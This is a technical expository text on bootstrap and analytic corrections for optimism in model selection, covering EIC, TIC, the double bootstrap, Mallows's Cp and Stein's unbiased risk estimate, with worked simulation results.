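Efron and Gong (1983) describe a theme of this work as "the substitution of raw computing power for theoretical analysis". The method soon spread beyond error rates. Efron notes in his article that it also applies to the log-likelihood, which Wong had used in the same year to choose how much to smooth an estimated density.

In 1997 Ishiguro, Sakamoto and Kitagawa, in *Bootstrapping Log Likelihood and EIC, an Extension of AIC*, turned the idea into a general criterion. Their motive was that AIC applies only to models fitted by maximum likelihood. Write $\hat\theta_b$ for the parameters refitted to the $b$-th bootstrap sample and $\hat L_b$ for the average log-likelihood over that sample. The extended information criterion (EIC) is

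$$\mathrm{EIC}=-2\sum_i\ell(x_i,\hat\theta)+\frac{2n}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[\hat L_b(\hat\theta_b)-\hat L(\hat\theta_b)\big].$$

The bootstrap criterion has the same form as AIC, TIC and GIC, but its correction is simulated rather than analytic. In *A Bootstrap Variant of AIC for State-Space Model Selection*, Cavanaugh and Shumway (1997) proposed a bootstrap correction for small samples in state-space models, where a hidden state changes over time.

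The biostatistician Frank Harrell's version drops the likelihood altogether and corrects any measure of performance. It is the bootstrap correction that medical researchers use most, according to Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*. The steps are those listed above, and one set of refits serves for every measure. Harrell's course notes, *Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, include a linear regression on 200 simulated cases with seven predictors, five of them pure noise. Some values were missing, so the notes fill them in 40 different ways and draw 50 bootstrap samples for each, making 2,000 refits in all:

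| Measure | Apparent | Refits on their bootstrap samples | Refits on the original data | Optimism | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ (share of variance explained) | 0.325 | 0.344 | 0.296 | 0.048 | 0.277 |
| Mean squared error | 1.084 | 1.039 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 1.175 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.951 |

The calibration slope is the slope from regressing the outcomes on the predictions, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For least squares, the slope on the fitting data is always 1, so the apparent value is uninformative. The bootstrap refits still give an estimate for new data, which is about 0.95.

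This method draws bootstrap samples of whole cases, keeping each case's inputs and response together. The estimate therefore applies to new cases with new inputs, not to new responses at the old inputs.

### Why no derivative is needed

The optimism depends on the population, so it is a functional. Let $b(F)$ be the total optimism of the log-likelihood when the model is fitted to $n$ draws from $F$. TIC and GIC evaluate only the first term of its expansion, $b_1$, at the empirical distribution $\hat F$. The bootstrap evaluates all of $b$ at $\hat F$ by drawing samples from $\hat F$ and refitting the model to each. Since $b(\hat F)=b_1(\hat F)+b_2(\hat F)/n+\cdots$, the simulation estimates every term, including those that nobody has derived. Each resample reweights the data, and refitting shows the actual change in the fit, which an influence function only approximates.

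Kitagawa and Konishi's bootstrap calculation requires only that the estimate not depend on the order of the observations. The accuracy of the result depends on $b(\hat F)$ being close to $b(F)$, but the calculation produces a number even when it isn't.

The sample is also less spread out than the population on average. In the four-number example, the true optimism in squared error is $2\sigma^2/n$, and the bootstrap gives $2\hat\sigma^2/n$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance with divisor $n$. On average, this is three quarters of the true value when $n=4$. TIC has the same kind of plug-in bias, and its average shortfall was $(b_2-\Delta b_1)/n$. The bootstrap's average shortfall is $-\Delta b_1/n$, because the simulation includes $b_2$ but does not correct the plug-in bias.

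### Simulation noise

A bootstrap correction varies for two reasons. First, a different data set would change $b(\hat F)$, as it would any correction estimated from data. Second, the average of $B$ draws only approximates $b(\hat F)$. If the difference from one draw has variance $v$, this average has simulation variance $v/B$.

For the total log-likelihood, $v$ grows with the sample size. The gap in each draw splits into the same three parts: the refit's gain on its bootstrap sample, its loss on the original data, and the difference between the two samples at the original parameters, $\hat L_b(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\hat\theta)$. The third part causes the growth. It averages exactly zero over all possible draws, because each draw picks observations at random from the original ones. But multiplied by $n$, it is the sum of $n$ random picks from the observed log-likelihoods, minus a constant, so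 its variance is $n$ times the variance of those log-likelihoods. For a normal model and normal data, this is about $n/2$.

For maximum likelihood with a correct model, the total gain and the total loss are each roughly half the sum of $p$ squared standard normal variables, and in any one draw the two are nearly equal. Their sum therefore has a mean of about $p$, which is the correction the analyst wants, and a variance of about $2p$, however large the sample. The plain version adds noise to this sum that grows with $n$.

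The remedy is to leave the mean-zero part out and average

$$\big[\hat L_b(\hat\theta_b)-\hat L_b(\hat\theta)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\hat\theta_b)\big].$$

This requires the original fit's score on each bootstrap sample but no further refits, and the analyst already has the original fit's log-likelihood for every observation. In the four-number example, with squared error, the mean-zero part contributes −0.75 to the draw's −0.63 and the other two parts contribute 0.125. With only four observations, leaving it out doesn't reduce the variance at all, but the gain grows quickly with the sample size. The variances below are from Kitagawa and Konishi's simulations, in which they fitted a mean and a variance to normal data. The last two columns translate them into the number of draws that brings the standard error of the total correction down to 0.1:

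| Observations | Variance per draw, plain | Variance per draw, reduced | Draws needed, plain | Draws needed, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.5 | 8.6 | 2,450 | 865 |
| 100 | 56.6 | 4.7 | 5,663 | 467 |
| 400 | 205.6 | 4.1 | 20,563 | 415 |
| 1,600 | 804.8 | 4.0 | 80,476 | 403 |

At 1,600 observations, the reduced correction needs about 1/200 as many draws as the plain correction for the same precision. With 100 draws, the plain correction has a standard error of 2.8, although the quantity it estimates is only 2, while the reduced correction has a standard error of 0.2.

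When the model is wrong, the numbers change, but the reduced version still has a much lower variance than the plain version. For Laplace data, the mean and the variance contribute 1 and 2.5 to the optimism, and the theoretical variance of the reduced version is $2(1^2+2.5^2)=14.5$. In Kitagawa and Konishi's simulations with 1,600 observations, the variance was 14.7 for the reduced version and 1,997 for the plain version.

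The reduction is also valid for any other score that averages over observations, such as squared error. $R^2$ isn't such an average, and its omitted part has a mean close to zero but not exactly zero. Omitting that part removes some noise but adds a little bias.

Efron's 1983 article gives another way to use fewer draws when the score is an average. The method groups the errors by how often each observation appears in the bootstrap sample. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the average error on observations that appear $h$ times, and $p_h$ the probability that an observation appears $h$ times. The bootstrap estimate of optimism is then $\sum_h(1-h)\,p_h\,\varepsilon_h$. The binomial distribution gives the probabilities exactly, so simulation is needed only to estimate the errors. Efron expected this to be considerably more efficient than the plain method when $B$ is small.

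### How many draws are enough?

Published advice calls for far fewer draws than the plain column of the table. Efron considered 25 to 200 draws "quite adequate". In his course notes, Harrell suggests about 100 for a basic correction and several hundred for a rigorous validation. His software defaults to 40, though an example in its documentation, *validate function* (Harrell, 2025), gives 150 as the usual number. A 2026 study of antibiotic resistance, *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, used 200 draws as a "computational compromise".

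The advice and the table are compatible because they serve different purposes. People usually report a model's performance as an average per case. On that scale, except in small samples, the simulation error of the plain bootstrap with $B$ draws is roughly the sampling error of the apparent performance divided by $\sqrt B$. With 100 draws, the simulation error is about a tenth of the sampling error, whether there are 400 cases or 40,000. Including it increases the total uncertainty by about half a per cent, so more draws would hardly improve the report.

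Choosing between models is more demanding. Shibata (1997) points out in *Bootstrap Estimate of Kullback-Leibler Information for Model Selection* that discriminating between nested models (where one is a special case of the other) requires an estimate accurate to the order of a constant, although the quantity being estimated grows in proportion to $n$. If an extra parameter is worth about one unit of log-likelihood, a standard error of 2.8 makes the comparison useless, so the variance reduction matters here. Using the same bootstrap samples for all the candidate models also helps, because their estimates then share much of the remaining noise.

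More draws can't reduce the variation between data sets. For 25 normal observations, the variance between data sets is about 0.25, whereas the simulation variance of the reduced version falls to 0.09 after 100 draws. Kitagawa and Konishi conclude that going beyond 100 draws is not worth the extra computation in that case. With 1,600 observations, simulation still accounts for about half of the total variance after 1,000 draws, but the total is so small (a standard deviation of 0.09) that few analysts would need more draws.

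The analyst can estimate $v$ from the sample variance of the differences in the first hundred draws, use it to calculate the standard error for any $B$, and continue drawing until the standard error is small enough for the decision at hand.

### Correcting the correction

The bootstrap estimates the bias of the apparent performance, but Efron saw "no obvious theoretical reason" for starting from that measure. The analyst could instead start from a corrected estimate of performance and use the bootstrap to estimate the bias that remains.

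One version starts from a formula, TIC's correction. For each bootstrap sample, the analyst refits the model, recalculates the correction, and subtracts it from the refitted model's log-likelihood on that sample. The analyst then subtracts the refitted model's log-likelihood on the original data. The average difference estimates the optimism that TIC's correction misses, including the part missed because of plug-in bias, and the analyst adds it to the original correction.

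The double bootstrap does the same without a formula. It draws second-level samples from each bootstrap sample, to find out what the bootstrap estimate of optimism would have been if that sample had been the data. If $\hat\omega$ is the estimate from the original data and $\bar\omega$ is the average estimate from the bootstrap samples, the double bootstrap estimate is

$$\hat\omega+(\hat\omega-\bar\omega)=2\hat\omega-\bar\omega.$$

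For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the ordinary bootstrap estimate of optimism, $\hat\omega$, is 6.25. The variance of a bootstrap sample is on average three quarters of the variance of the data, so the average estimate from bootstrap samples, $\bar\omega$, is 4.69. The double bootstrap assumes that $\hat\omega$ is below the true optimism by the same amount that $\bar\omega$ is below $\hat\omega$. It therefore adds the difference, 1.56, to $\hat\omega$ and gives 7.81. Over repeated samples of four, the ordinary bootstrap averages 3/4 of the true optimism in this problem and the double bootstrap averages 15/16. With $n$ observations, the double bootstrap reduces the relative bias from $1/n$ to $1/n^2$.

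Kitagawa and Konishi's simulations show the improvement for the normal model with unknown mean and variance:

| Total optimism | Normal data, 25 | Normal data, 100 | Laplace data, 25 | Laplace data, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.27 | 2.06 | 3.88 | 3.57 |
| Bootstrap | 2.22 | 2.04 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Bootstrap after a TIC correction | 2.26 | 2.06 | 3.65 | 3.51 |
| Double bootstrap | 2.26 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 3.49 |

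For 100 Laplace observations, either method removes about two thirds of the bootstrap's shortfall. For normal data there was little left to remove.

Two nested loops of 200 draws would require 40,000 refits, but Efron reduced this to 400. The formula uses only the average $\bar\omega$, so it doesn't require a precise estimate for each bootstrap sample. One second-level draw from each of the 200 first-level samples is enough, which adds 200 refits to the 200 ordinary ones.

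Reducing bias did not reliably reduce error in Efron's five experiments. The double bootstrap succeeded most clearly in a classification problem with five predictors and 14 cases, where the true optimism was 0.184. Its estimates averaged 0.184, compared with 0.103 for the ordinary bootstrap, but their standard deviation was 0.054 rather than 0.031. The mean squared error of the corrected error rate fell only from 0.0210 to 0.0190. It also fell slightly in one other experiment and rose in the remaining three. A double bootstrap seems worthwhile mainly when the fit is flexible enough, relative to the data, for the ordinary bootstrap to be badly biased.

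Confidence intervals for a corrected performance also need nested resampling, and Efron's shortcut doesn't work there. The interval depends on the spread of the corrected values, so each outer sample needs its own accurate correction. Noma and colleagues count 4,000,000 refits for 2,000 draws at each level. Using too few inner draws makes the interval too wide, because their simulation noise adds to the spread. If the standard deviation of the noise is half the true standard deviation of the corrected values, the apparent standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.25}$ times the true one, or 12 per cent too large. Takano and colleagues therefore ran a pilot study, with 150 simulated data sets and 500 outer samples, just to choose the number of inner draws.

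### When a refit breaks down

With four observations, one bootstrap sample in 64 consists of one value repeated four times. A normal model fitted to such a sample has zero variance, so its log-likelihood is infinite on the bootstrap sample and minus infinity on the original data. Drawing even one such sample makes the estimated optimism infinite.

Exact repeats of this kind practically never occur with 25 observations, but bootstrap samples that come close can still distort the estimate. A bootstrap sample with the same mean as the data and a fraction $r$ of their variance contributes $\tfrac n2(r+1/r-2)$ to the reduced version of the total correction. For $n=25$ and $r=0.2$ that is 40, while the true optimism is 2.27. Kitagawa and Konishi warn of this problem for samples of about 25 or fewer observations and recommend setting a threshold to exclude such draws.

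The drawback of a threshold is that the remaining draws no longer average to the original data. This may explain an odd result in the simulations where Kitagawa and Konishi fitted the normal model by robust estimates. With 25 observations, the part that should average zero averaged −0.31, so the plain version gave 2.28 and the reduced version 2.58. The two versions agreed with 100 or more observations.

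Logistic regression can break down even in larger samples. If some combination of the predictors separates the patients with the outcome from those without it, the maximum likelihood coefficients are infinite. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct patients, and the repeated ones do not help prevent separation. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) proves that in large samples a bootstrap refit almost surely has finite coefficients if the number of predictors per patient is below 0.632 times a threshold that depends on signal strength. When the predictors are pure noise and both outcomes are equally common, classical theory puts the threshold for the original data at one predictor for every two patients, so the limit for bootstrap refits is about one for every three. Between those limits, the original model has a finite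 fit but most of its bootstrap refits do not.

Harrell's software reports each corrected measure with the number of refits that succeeded. If that number is well below $B$, the average optimism comes from the bootstrap samples that were easy to fit.

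## Which correction comes closer to the true optimism?

With few parameters, the bootstrap usually comes closer to the true optimism than the analytical formula on average, but its estimates vary more from one data set to the next. In small samples from heavy-tailed populations, the extra variance can outweigh the smaller bias. When the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations, both corrections can be badly wrong, and more data doesn't help if the fraction stays the same.

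### Remaining bias

GIC and the bootstrap both remove the leading term of the optimism. At the next order, GIC's total correction falls short by $(b_2-\Delta b_1)/n$ on average, and the bootstrap's by $-\Delta b_1/n$. Kitagawa and Konishi therefore expect the bootstrap to be less biased than GIC whenever $|\Delta b_1|<|b_2-\Delta b_1|$.

The bootstrap comes closer to the true optimism than the formula does in all three cases worked out earlier for the normal model with unknown mean and variance. For normal data, the formula falls short by $9/n$ and the bootstrap by $3/n$. For Laplace data, the formula falls short by $48/n$ and the bootstrap by $42/n$. For uniform data, the formula falls short by $2.8/n$, while the bootstrap overshoots by $1.3/n$.

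But the inequality can fail. At equal variance, Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom has a smaller fourth moment than the Laplace distribution but a larger sixth moment. For this t distribution, Kitagawa and Konishi's expressions give $b_2=-27$ and $\Delta b_1=-92$, so the formula falls short by $65/n$ and the bootstrap by $92/n$. The second-order term is negative here, so including it moves the bootstrap further from the true optimism.

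Kitagawa and Konishi checked the theory by fitting the normal model to a million simulated data sets at each of six sample sizes. For Laplace data, they estimated the true optimism from 100 million simulations. With 25 observations, the bootstrap comes closest on average for both normal and Laplace data. For normal data, the true total optimism is 2.273, and the bootstrap averages 2.217 while the formula with estimated moments averages 1.884. For Laplace data, the true value is 3.875, and the bootstrap averages 3.433 while the formula averages 2.594. AIC's correction is 2 in both cases.

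The table compares the average shortfalls in these simulations with the ones that the expansion predicts:

| Data and sample size | Formula, predicted | Formula, simulated | Bootstrap, predicted | Bootstrap, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 25 | 0.36 | 0.389 | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| Normal, 100 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| Normal, 800 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Laplace, 25 | 1.92 | 1.281 | 1.68 | 0.442 |
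| Laplace, 100 | 0.48 | 0.406 | 0.42 | 0.240 |
| Laplace, 800 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.048 |

For normal data, the expansion is a good guide from about 100 observations, and for the formula it is already close at 25. For Laplace data, it is a good guide only from several hundred observations. It overstates the bootstrap's shortfall by three quarters at 100 observations, about a quarter at 400, and about a tenth at 800.

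The expansion also understates the bootstrap's advantage on small Laplace samples. It predicts that the bootstrap removes only an eighth of the formula's shortfall, but with 25 observations the bootstrap removes two thirds of it. Part of this success comes from errors that cancel. The estimate of $b_1$ averages 2.594 instead of 3.5, so it is 0.91 too small. The estimate of $b_2/n$ averages 0.70 instead of 0.24, so it is 0.46 too large, mainly because the sixth moment enters $b_2$ with a negative sign and small samples understate it. Higher-order terms, which the bootstrap includes automatically, add another 0.14. The bootstrap's average falls from 3.433 to 3.301 between 25 and 50 observations before rising towards 3.5.

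An analyst who has derived the second-order terms can estimate them and add them to the formula's correction. For Laplace data, this raises the average correction to 3.283 with 25 observations, still below the bootstrap's. With 100 observations it gives 3.494, much closer to the true 3.572 than the bootstrap's 3.332. But running the bootstrap on top of a TIC correction does just as well and doesn't require deriving those terms.

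Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, repeated the comparison with up to 1,600 observations and got almost the same averages. Kitagawa attributes the formula's shortfall on Laplace data to the sample fourth moment, which for 25 observations from a population with variance 1 averages 5.31 instead of 6, with a variance of 75. This explains only part of the shortfall, because a fourth moment of 5.31 with the correct variance would give a correction of 3.16, not 2.59. Most of the shortfall comes from the sample variance in the denominator, which extreme values also inflate.

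### Variance can reverse the ranking

A correction that is right on average can still be far off in the one sample the analyst has. Kitagawa and Konishi report how much the estimates vary across data sets, using 1,000 bootstrap draws per data set and the version of the bootstrap with reduced simulation noise. For 25 Laplace observations, the variance is 0.77 for the formula and 3.40 for the bootstrap. Simulation noise accounts for only about 0.03 of the 3.40, so more draws would hardly reduce the variance.

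Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the mean squared error of the correction. Kitagawa and Konishi don't report this figure, but it follows from their tables:

| Mean squared error of the total correction | AIC | Formula (TIC) | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data, 25 observations | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Normal data, 100 observations | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Normal data, 400 observations | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
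| Laplace data, 25 observations | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Laplace data, 100 observations | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Laplace data, 400 observations | 2.3 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

For normal data, AIC comes closest by a wide margin because its correction is nearly right and has no variance. For 25 Laplace observations, the formula has the smallest error, although its bias is almost three times the bootstrap's. The bootstrap does no better there than AIC, which always subtracts 2. From 100 observations on, the formula and the bootstrap are about equally accurate, and most of the bootstrap's disadvantage at 400 normal observations is simulation noise.

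The bootstrap correction varies so much in small samples because a single observation can dominate it. Suppose that one of 25 observations is so extreme that the other 24 have only a fifth of the full sample's variance. A bootstrap sample misses that observation with probability 0.36, and the refitted variance is then about a fifth of the original. Each such draw contributes about 40 to the correction, as calculated earlier, so the average over all draws is at least 14. If the other observations are roughly normal, the formula gives about 8 for the same data. The bootstrap correction has no upper limit, but the formula can't exceed 12 for any 25 observations, because the ratio of fourth moment to squared variance can't exceed about 23 in a sample of that size.

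These mean squared errors cover only the correction term. The corrected log-likelihood also contains the sampling noise of the apparent log-likelihood, which has a variance of about 31 for 25 Laplace observations. The difference between 2.4 and 3.6 is therefore minor when reporting one model's performance. It matters more when comparing models on the same data, because much of the sampling noise then cancels.

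*Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) proposes a criterion called QIC, which is meant to have less bias than AIC in small samples and less variance than TIC, the bootstrap or cross-validation. QIC's bias is negligible in small samples only under certain conditions, one of which is that the model can represent the true distribution.

### Other estimators and real data

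Kitagawa and Konishi's robust fits of the normal model use the median and the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the observations from their median, rescaled to estimate the standard deviation). For normal data, the first-order formula gives a correction of 2, as it does for maximum likelihood. The bootstrap correction averaged 2.58 with 25 observations, 2.25 with 100, and 2.01 with 400 or 1,600.

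The two parts of the optimism are very unequal for the median and the median absolute deviation. With 1,600 observations, the fitting gain averaged −0.16 and the estimation loss 2.16, compared with 1 each for maximum likelihood. The gain is negative because these estimators don't maximise the likelihood. They are also less precise than maximum likelihood, which raises the loss by as much as it lowers the gain. The bootstrap recovered the sum without an influence function, but with 100 observations its estimates had almost five times the variance of those for maximum likelihood. Kitagawa and Konishi give no true value for this case, so their results for it don't show which correction is closer in small samples.

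Kitagawa's 2025 article gives the true optimism for another estimator whose loss has a corner. The Laplace model's log-likelihood depends on each observation's absolute distance from the centre, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre is the median. Kitagawa finds that TIC is undefined here because the second derivative with respect to the centre is zero wherever it exists. For 100 normal observations, the true optimism of the Laplace model was 2.151 and the bootstrap averaged 2.176. For 100 Laplace observations, the true optimism was 2.096 and the bootstrap averaged 2.075.

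The general formula still works if the analyst uses influence functions instead of averaging second derivatives. For normal data, the median contributes $\pi/2$ and the scale estimate $\pi/2-1$, for a total of $\pi-1\approx2.14$. This is close to the true optimism found by simulation, although in practice the analyst would have to estimate the density of the data at the median. The bootstrap's main advantage here is that it avoids this step.

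On real data the true optimism is unknown, so researchers can only check whether the two corrections agree. Golden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to three public data sets, on liver patients (583 records), cars (1,728) and white wines (4,898). They compared the analytic estimate of prediction error, which uses $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)/n$, with a bootstrap estimate from about 550 pairs of bootstrap samples, fitting the model to one sample in each pair and testing it on the other. They repeated this with five random seeds. The average difference between the two estimates was 0.2 per cent for the liver and car data and 0.04 per cent for the wines.

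These percentages refer to the whole prediction error, of which optimism is a small part. A correctly specified logistic model with 12 parameters and 4,898 records has an optimism of about $12/4898=0.0024$. If the prediction error is about 0.5, a difference of 0.04 per cent is 0.0002, or 8 per cent of the optimism.

Much of that small difference may be simulation noise. If the loss on a single record has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 550 pairs has a standard error of about 0.0010 for the liver data and 0.0003 for the wines. The reported differences are about this size, so the two corrections agree as closely as the experiment could detect. The theory predicts this agreement for large samples and few parameters, because the second-order terms are then negligible.

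### When the number of parameters grows with the sample

The comparison changes when the model has many parameters for its sample size. Yanagihara and Fujisawa simulated ridge regression with 20 observations, eight predictors and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The penalty weight that gave the best predictions was 0.78. With normal errors, minimizing GIC gave an average weight of 0.28, while leave-one-out cross-validation gave 0.90. GIC's weight was too small because GIC corrects too little for the optimism of flexible fits. With no penalty, the exact optimism in squared error for new inputs is 28, but GIC's correction averages only about 11. Yanagihara and Fujisawa left out the bootstrap because of the computation it requires.

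For least squares, the bootstrap's error can be worked out as well. In a large sample, the number of times $w$ that an observation appears in a bootstrap sample is roughly a Poisson variable with mean 1. Let $c$ be the solution of

$$E\left[\frac{cw}{1+cw}\right]=\frac pn .$$

With normally distributed inputs, the refit's residual for an observation drawn $w$ times is $1+cw$ times smaller than it would be if the refit had not used the observation. Averaging the squared residuals over $w$ gives the refit's error on its bootstrap sample and on the original data. The results for a correct linear model with noise variance 1 are:

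| Optimism in squared error, new inputs, large sample | One parameter per 10 observations | One parameter per 2 observations |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| Formula, noise variance known | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Formula, estimated from the residuals | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Bootstrap | 0.19 | 1.78 |

The formula underestimates the optimism because it omits the higher-order terms, which no longer vanish, and estimates the noise from residuals that the fit has already shrunk. With one parameter for every two observations, these errors reduce its estimate to a third of the true value.

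The bootstrap overestimates the optimism in that case because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct observations, so the refits have about 0.8 parameters per distinct observation instead of 0.5. Their error averages 0.18 on their own bootstrap samples and 1.95 on the original data, which gives an estimated optimism of 1.77. The original fit has an apparent error of 0.50 and an error of 2.00 on new data, so its true optimism is 1.50. The bootstrap estimate is still much closer than the formula's.

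For logistic regression, *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* proves that the bootstrap correction can stay biased as the number of patients grows, if the number of predictors grows in proportion. More bootstrap draws do not remove this bias. The proof assumes normally distributed predictors and no penalty.

The size of the bias depends on the performance measure. It can be substantial for the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one without it. If the predictors are pure noise and there is one for every ten patients, the true AUC is 0.5, but the apparent AUC is about 0.18 higher, according to an approximation for small ratios of predictors to patients. A model refitted to a bootstrap sample exceeds 0.5 by $\sqrt2$ times that amount on the sample, because repeated patients have extra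 influence. On the original data it exceeds 0.5 by $1/\sqrt2$ times that amount, because it was fitted to most of the same patients. The bootstrap estimates optimism as the difference between these two excesses, which is $1/\sqrt2$, or 71 per cent, of the real optimism. The other 29 per cent remains, so the corrected AUC is about 0.55.

The simulations agree closely with the theory. With weakly predictive data, 1,000 patients and 100 predictors, the true AUC averaged 0.534 and the bootstrap-corrected AUC was 0.046 too high. The error was the same with 2,000 patients and 200 predictors. The bias was much smaller for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Across 38 combinations of prevalence, signal strength and predictor ratio, the bias stayed below 5 per cent of the true score, and was positive in some and negative in others.

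The same work derives an analytic correction that needs only the original fit. Write $\hat\pi_i$ for patient $i$'s fitted probability and $d_i=\hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i)$. The analyst first finds the number $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\lambda d_i}{1+\lambda d_i}=\frac pn,$$

where $p$ leaves out the intercept. The next step is to add $\lambda(\hat\pi_i-y_i)$ to each patient's fitted log-odds, which moves the prediction away from the patient's own outcome $y_i$ and so undoes the average self-influence. The analyst then calculates the AUC or any other measure from the adjusted predictions.

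In least squares every $d_i$ is 1, so the adjustment divides each residual by $1-p/n$. For the earlier regression with 50 parameters and 100 observations, this turns the expected training error of 0.50 into $0.50/0.5^2=2.00$, compared with a true error of 2.02 at new inputs. In ten simulated logistic settings, the average error in the AUC was between −0.004 and 0.002 for this correction and between 0.006 and 0.081 for the bootstrap. The guarantee depends on the distribution of the predictors. It extends to some designs with binary or skewed predictors, but the correction stays biased in some heavy-tailed designs constructed in the article.

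The pattern also appeared in records of 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients. The article fitted a logistic regression with 34 predictors to 200 random subsets of each size and measured the AUC on the remaining patients:

| Patients in the subset | Predictors per patient | Bootstrap, average AUC error | Single-fit correction, average AUC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 0.02 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
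| 680 | 0.05 | +0.007 | −0.001 |
| 340 | 0.1 | +0.017 | −0.005 |
| 170 | 0.2 | +0.076 | +0.012 |

At 170 patients, 49 per cent of the bootstrap refits failed. The bootstrap average there comes from the refits that succeeded.

For logistic regression with or without a ridge penalty, the article proves that TIC's correction gives valid large-sample confidence intervals for the average negative log-likelihood on new patients if the number of parameters grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$. If the sample grows a thousandfold, for example, the number of parameters must grow by less than a hundredfold. This rate doesn't determine how many parameters are safe at a given sample size. The result also requires, among other conditions, that the loss curve enough around its minimum, but the model need not be correct.

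## What is gained by assuming a model for the noise?

Assuming a model for the noise makes the correction for optimism less variable, but biases it if the noise model is wrong. TIC and the bootstrap estimate how noisy the data are from the residuals. An analyst who assumes, for example, that the errors are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$ can use the covariance identity instead. It gives the optimism of squared error as $2/n$ times the sum of the covariances between each response and its fitted value, so the analyst then needs to find those covariances.

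### Linear fits and Mallows's Cp

The statistician Colin Mallows solved the simplest case in 1973. For fitted values $\hat y=My$, where the matrix $M$ depends only on the inputs, each covariance is $\sigma^2M_{ii}$, as it was for least squares, because different responses are uncorrelated. Mallows's Cp adds the resulting penalty to the apparent error:

$$C_p=\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(M).$$

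The errors need not be normal. Statisticians call the sum of the covariances divided by $\sigma^2$ the degrees of freedom, which for least squares is the number of parameters. For ridge regression it is $\sum_j e_j/(e_j+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty weight and the $e_j$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ for input matrix $X$. If there are ten coefficients, all ten eigenvalues are 100, and the penalty weight is also 100, ridge regression has five degrees of freedom.

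*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* fits a fourth-degree polynomial, with five coefficients, to 20 simulated points whose noise variance is 2. The apparent error is 1.99, so Cp is $1.99+2\times2\times5/20=2.99$. Estimating the variance from the residuals instead gives 2.65, which raises Cp to 3.32. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from a fit to the others, gives 3.59, and a single point accounts for 40 per cent of that. The true error of this fit is 2.40, so all three estimates are too high.

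The variance estimate should come from a model large enough to contain the truth. If the model is too small, its misfit counts as noise and the penalty is too large on average. A model larger than necessary does little harm. In a small experiment by Efron, estimating the variance from a fifth-degree polynomial worked as well as using the correct quadratic.

### Stein's formula for smooth fits

If the fit is not linear in the responses, the covariance has no such simple form. In 1981 Charles Stein showed that normal noise turns it into a derivative. Let $f$ be the normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which satisfies $f'(y)=-(y-\mu)f(y)/\sigma^2$. Hold the other responses fixed and write $g(y)$ for the fitted value as a function of its own response. Integration by parts gives

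$$\mathrm{Cov}(y,g(y))=\int(y-\mu)\,g\,f\,dy=-\sigma^2\!\int g\,f'\,dy=\sigma^2\!\int g'f\,dy=\sigma^2E[g'(y)].$$

The derivative is observable, although the covariance is not. Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), written here for prediction error, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SURE}=\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

For a linear fit, the derivative is $M_{ii}$ and SURE reduces to Cp. The sign of the derivative also determines the sign of the optimism. Zhang (2004) points out in *Comment* that apparent error is too low when raising a response raises its own fitted value, and too high when raising it lowers the fitted value.

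The fit may have corners, as the lasso's does, but not jumps, because the integration by parts fails at a jump. With orthonormal predictors (uncorrelated and scaled to unit length), the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. The slope is 1 for each coefficient that stays nonzero and 0 for the rest, so the degrees of freedom are the expected number of selected variables. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, explains that choosing variables from the data adds to the covariance, but shrinking their coefficients removes exactly as much. This result also holds for correlated predictors, though it is harder to prove. Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani (2021), in *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques*, note that the main contribution of many articles on SURE was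 to calculate this derivative for one class of models.

### Simulating from the fitted model

The parametric bootstrap avoids computing the derivative. The analyst simulates new responses at the original inputs from the fitted model, for example by adding normal noise to the fitted values, and refits the model to each simulated data set. The penalty is $2/n$ times the sum of the covariances, across simulations, between each response and its own fitted value.

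For a linear fit, this covariance is $\sigma^2M_{ii}$ no matter where the simulated responses are centred, so with enough simulations the parametric bootstrap reproduces Cp. For smooth nonlinear fits, the bootstrap estimate should be close to SURE. In one of Efron's examples, a smooth curve relates kidney function to age in 157 people. Summing the derivatives gives 6.67 degrees of freedom, and a thousand simulations give 6.81.

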